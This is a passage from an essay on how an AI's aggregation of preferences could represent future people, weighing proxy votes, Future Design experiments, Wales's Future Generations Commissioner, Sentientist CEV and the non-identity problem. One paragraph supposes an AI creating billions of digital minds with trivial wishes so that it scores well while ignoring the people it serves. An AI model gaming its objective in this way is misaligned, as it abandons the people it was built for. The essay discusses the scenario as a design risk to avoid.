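Even a parent who faithfully represents their children may not represent people born much later. Van Parijs points out that older voters have little to gain from the way of life that causes long-term damage, so they may judge it more impartially. In a 1990 Swiss referendum on giving up nuclear power, support was 64 percent among people under 30 and 32 percent among people in their fifties, but 46 percent among those over 60. Shifting votes from older voters to parents might help today's children at the expense of their great-grandchildren.

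Older children may not need a proxy. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations (2024) proposes letting citizens of any age register to vote when they feel ready. This would let the 15-year-old whose parents want him to keep quiet about being gay speak for himself. An AI could similarly ask children directly and use a proxy only for those too young to answer.

### Someone in the room

People born in 2100 can't register, and the principle of one person, one vote doesn't determine how many proxy votes they should get. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, tested proxy votes in a game where groups of three students played one after another. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger amount, every later group would have 900 yen less to choose from. Each later group faced the same kind of choice.

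*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) had used this game to test a method called Future Design. Each group talked for up to ten minutes before deciding. In some groups, one member drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This "imaginary future generation" had no extra vote and was paid from the group's money like everyone else.

| How each group decided | Groups that chose the sustainable option |
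|---|---|
| Secret ballot, one vote each | 9% |
| Secret ballot, one member also has a proxy vote | 15% |
| Secret ballot, every member also has a proxy vote | 17% |
| Discussion | 28% |
| Discussion, with one member speaking for later groups | 60% |

The two discussion rows represent 7 of 25 groups and 21 of 35. The ballot figures come from simulations in which Katsuki and Hizen repeatedly combined real students' votes into new groups. The two experiments took place years apart, so we can't be sure how much of the difference is due to discussion. But within each experiment, adding a speaker had a much larger effect than adding a vote.

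The speaker seems to have worked by changing what everyone talked about, since the other two members also said more in favor of the sustainable option. Groups with few generous members chose that option about as often as groups made up entirely of generous people, as long as someone spoke for the future.

Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, and many other local governments have also used imaginary future generations in their planning, according to the Japan Economic Foundation. An AI could simulate such a speaker at every stage of its reasoning. However, the speaker only argues for future people and doesn't give them any weight in the decision. In 14 of the 35 groups, the students listened to the speaker and still took the larger amount.

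### A commissioner for people not yet born

Van Parijs discusses a more permanent speaker, a "Guardian" whom governments would have to hear before doing anything with large and irreversible effects. People often agree that they shouldn't leave their descendants worse off, but disagree about whether a pension system or a nuclear plant will do so. A Guardian with good evidence could make it harder for people to believe whatever suits them.

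Wales has an institution of this kind, the Future Generations Commissioner, created by the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years. The commissioner can review how a public body makes decisions and recommend changes, but can't veto anything. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to achieve the same aim, and it must publish its response.

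The best-known test was a plan to build a motorway around Newport for more than a billion pounds. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed the road but could not block it. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, canceled it in 2019, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much Howe's opposition mattered.

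Governments can also get rid of an office that speaks for future people, who have no vote on the decision. Israel and Hungary both created such offices, and the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice* has a chapter on each. Israel let its commission lapse in 2006, when the first commissioner's term ended. Hungary folded its ombudsman into a general human rights office in 2012.

### Counting everyone who exists

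A designer could instead have the AI count absent people's preferences directly. Moret, who argued that CEV is too risky for beings outside the extrapolation base, proposes Sentientist CEV. It aims to do what all present and future sentient beings would agree on after idealization. The AI would work out their wishes as CEV does for living people, so no guardian would need to state them.

Future beings join the base only once they exist, though. At any moment, the AI acts on the sum of the idealized wishes of everyone who exists then. When a child is born, the AI's next decision takes her wishes into account.

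Suppose E will be born in the town next year. If the town can still spend the road's budget on a clinic then, the sum will include E's ten points, and the clinic will win by 14 to 9. But if the AI has already built the road on the only suitable site, E will join the base too late to affect the choice. Moret argues that terrible suffering would almost certainly stop once the victims existed, because they would oppose it so strongly. This is plausible for suffering that the AI can still end, but until people are born, they depend on others' concern.

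Moret accepts this delay because counting future beings in advance could be disastrous. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone it expected to exist after its actions, it could create billions of digital minds that wanted something trivial, such as to count to ten, and satisfy them all. Their wishes would outweigh everyone else's, so the AI would score very well while ignoring the people it was meant to serve. Under Moret's rule, those who already exist decide which minds to create, knowing that the new minds will then have a say.

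That prevents the AI from choosing its own electorate, but a faction of people might still choose one. If 51 of 100 people control the decision, they could create 200 minds that agree with them and hold 251 of the 300 places. Moret expects idealized people to recognize that they shouldn't give control to worthless preferences, but the people in the faction may not consider their own preferences worthless.

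Baum describes a milder version of the same problem. Most humans may not want to become "posthumans", people greatly changed by technology. If only existing humans count, posthumans may never exist, however much they would have enjoyed their lives. If posthumans count before they exist, their wish to exist could weigh against humans' wish to stay as they are.

### How would an AI know what they want?

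Baum points out that people who don't exist yet can't be surveyed or have their brains scanned, so measurement by proxy may be the only option. The proxy could be an AI, since even a crude rule predicted patients' treatment choices about as well as their relatives did.

Language models can imitate particular people fairly well in some tests. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each, then had a model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched the participants' answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

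A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2, so the twins were poor at predicting how a person differed from others. They were also more accurate for richer, better-educated and politically moderate people. If other AI proxies show the same pattern, they will be least reliable for some of the people designers are most likely to leave out.

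Newer models may well do better, and we can check their predictions about living people by asking those people. But nobody can check a prediction about someone born in 2100 until it is too late to matter. An AI can be fairly sure that this person will want clean water and not want cancer, but it has little evidence about whether they will want to live in a city or keep a national park. That is a reason to trust a proxy for future people more on basic needs than on tastes.

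### Which people, and how many?

The AI's decision may also determine who is born. If the town builds the road, people will take different jobs and meet different partners, and in a hundred years the population may be entirely different people. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem.

Suppose the town is choosing between two housing plans. Under the first, Ida will be born and have a life worth 10 points. Under the second, Otto and Olga will be born rather than Ida, with lives worth 6 points each. If the town chooses the second plan, Otto can't complain that he got 6 points instead of 10, because under the first plan he would never have lived. Ida can't complain either, since she will never exist.

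An AI that appoints a proxy for each future person has to know whom to represent before it makes the choice that determines who will exist. Suppose one plan would produce one person whose life scores 10 points, and a second would produce two other people whose lives average 6. If the AI represents all three and adds up their points, the second plan wins by 12 to 10. If it compares average lives, the first wins by 10 to 6. If it counts only people who will exist whichever plan it chooses, none of the three counts.

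One way around this is to appoint a proxy for whoever lives in the town in 2100, without naming anyone. This works well when both plans lead to the same number of people. For example, the proxy can object to polluting the river even though the pollution will change who is born to drink from it. When the numbers differ, the proxy's instructions have to specify how to weigh the number of lives against their quality. A proxy who wants the best life for whoever lives there will choose Ida's plan, and so treat one better life as preferable to two slightly worse ones. Philosophers disagree deeply about this choice, and a designer still has to make it even if they call it a question of measurement.

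### Being outnumbered

Even if the AI knew who would exist, future people might be so numerous that they would outweigh the living. Suppose eight billion people are alive and eight trillion will be born later. If each person has a weight of 1, the living have about a thousandth of the total weight. The AI would take 900 points from every living person to give each future person one point, since the loss would be 7.2 trillion and the gain 8 trillion.

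Some people will accept this as what equal concern requires. A designer who disagrees could give future people as a group the same total weight as living people. But each future person would then count for only a thousandth as much as a living one, and that fraction would change if the AI's population forecast did.

Digital minds make the problem worse because someone can copy them on purpose. Baum warns that AIs with standing could easily drown out humans. But he also thinks excluding them just to avoid losing would arguably be unjust, and compares it to white South Africans denying the vote to the black majority. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Baum quotes, would avoid the dilemma by never building AIs that deserve standing. Baum objects that this could mean giving up some of the most useful AIs.

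A designer could also make copies share a single unit of influence. This would remove the incentive to copy a mind just to win a vote, but it seems wrong if the copies can suffer. If someone copies a mind 1,000 times and all the copies are in pain, each copy's pain matters as much as it would if that copy were the only one. It would be better to separate influence over the rules from protection against harm, so that the copies could share one vote while each has a full claim not to suffer. Whoever made the copies might then have to pay for their care, since otherwise people could still use copies to claim other people's resources.

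### Who chooses the proxy?

Suppose an AI developer appoints a philosopher to represent everyone not yet born. If the philosopher agrees with David Benatar, who argues that bringing people into existence can harm them but can't benefit them, the philosopher may recommend that no one else be born. Baum uses Benatar to show that careful reflection can lead someone to a catastrophic conclusion. Another appointee might want as many people as possible, and both could sincerely claim to speak for the same trillions of future people.

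In the later paper on manipulation, Baum lists other ways to control the result besides appointing the right person, including giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions and killing rivals. A rule that gives future people great weight makes manipulation more valuable, because whoever controls their proxy controls all of that weight. If A speaks for E alone, A gains only one extra vote by being dishonest, but a proxy for eight trillion people could outvote everyone alive.

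Kamijo and colleagues had their speakers draw cards, and a lottery could similarly choose the proxy. This would prevent officials from picking someone convenient, though somebody would still write the instructions. Several proxies with different views could also report separately and publish their evidence so that others could challenge it. These measures wouldn't remove the designer's power, but they would make it harder to hide.

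### Protections outside the count

Baum argues that designers need to judge changes to the process by an ethical standard that doesn't come from society's combined values. Part of that standard could be a set of fixed protections. For example, the town could forbid any project that left someone with nothing when another would give everyone something. The road gives E nothing, so the AI would have to build the clinic. It wouldn't need to know how much A loves E, or whether E values the clinic at ten points or a thousand.

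Fixed protections handle some of the problems above fairly well. A rule that the town's residents in 2100 must have clean water doesn't require anyone to know their names, and adding more voters doesn't weaken it. It also gives nobody the power to cast trillions of votes.

But such a rule protects people only up to a minimum. If the road gave E one point, the rule would allow it, and the road would win by 9 to 4 even though the clinic was worth ten points to E. Protections can also conflict. Van Parijs asks what we should do if keeping the next generation as well off as we are would make it impossible for later generations to be as well off. An AI that must always protect both the next generation and later ones would then have no permissible option.

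Someone also has to write the rules and enforce them. Yudkowsky refused to put a bill of rights into CEV because the programmers would be deciding for everyone, but they also decide for everyone when they leave people out. Van Parijs considers a Guardian who could take governments to court for breaking constitutional promises to future generations. He argues that even a parliament willing to make such promises could need a court to enforce them, because politicians may accept a principle in general and then come under pressure to abandon it in a particular case. The same could be true of an AI's designers, who may find it easier to protect future people before they know what they will have to give up to do so.

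### What happens to A's concern?

Once E has standing, adding A's concern for E to the sum would give E extra weight for being loved, and newcomers like G would lose out to E again. It makes more sense to treat A as a source of information about E. A may know that E can't climb stairs or hates hospitals, and this can improve the AI's estimate of what E wants without raising E's weight above 1. The AI can also count A's own grief if E suffers, as Ng would, and A can still use A's own share to help E.

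Carers may also give less weight to the people they care about once someone else is responsible for them. Van Parijs considers this worry about votes for children and compares it with votes for women. Men may have felt less duty to represent their wives once women could vote, but he has little doubt that women gained far more than they lost. The results for mothers in the online experiment suggest that the loss can be real, and it could matter a lot if the new weight is small. Suppose the town gives E a token weight of 0.3, and A's concern for E falls from 0.8 to 0.1 because A assumes E is now taken care of. Even if the AI counts both, E's weight is only 0.4, down from 0.8. The clinic's total falls from 12 to 8, so the town builds the road.

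With a full weight of 1, E would get the clinic even if A stopped caring. A designer who wants to ignore carers' feelings should therefore first give full weight to the people being cared for. For anyone who has no standing yet, including, under Moret's rule, everyone not yet born, the AI should keep counting other people's concern for them.
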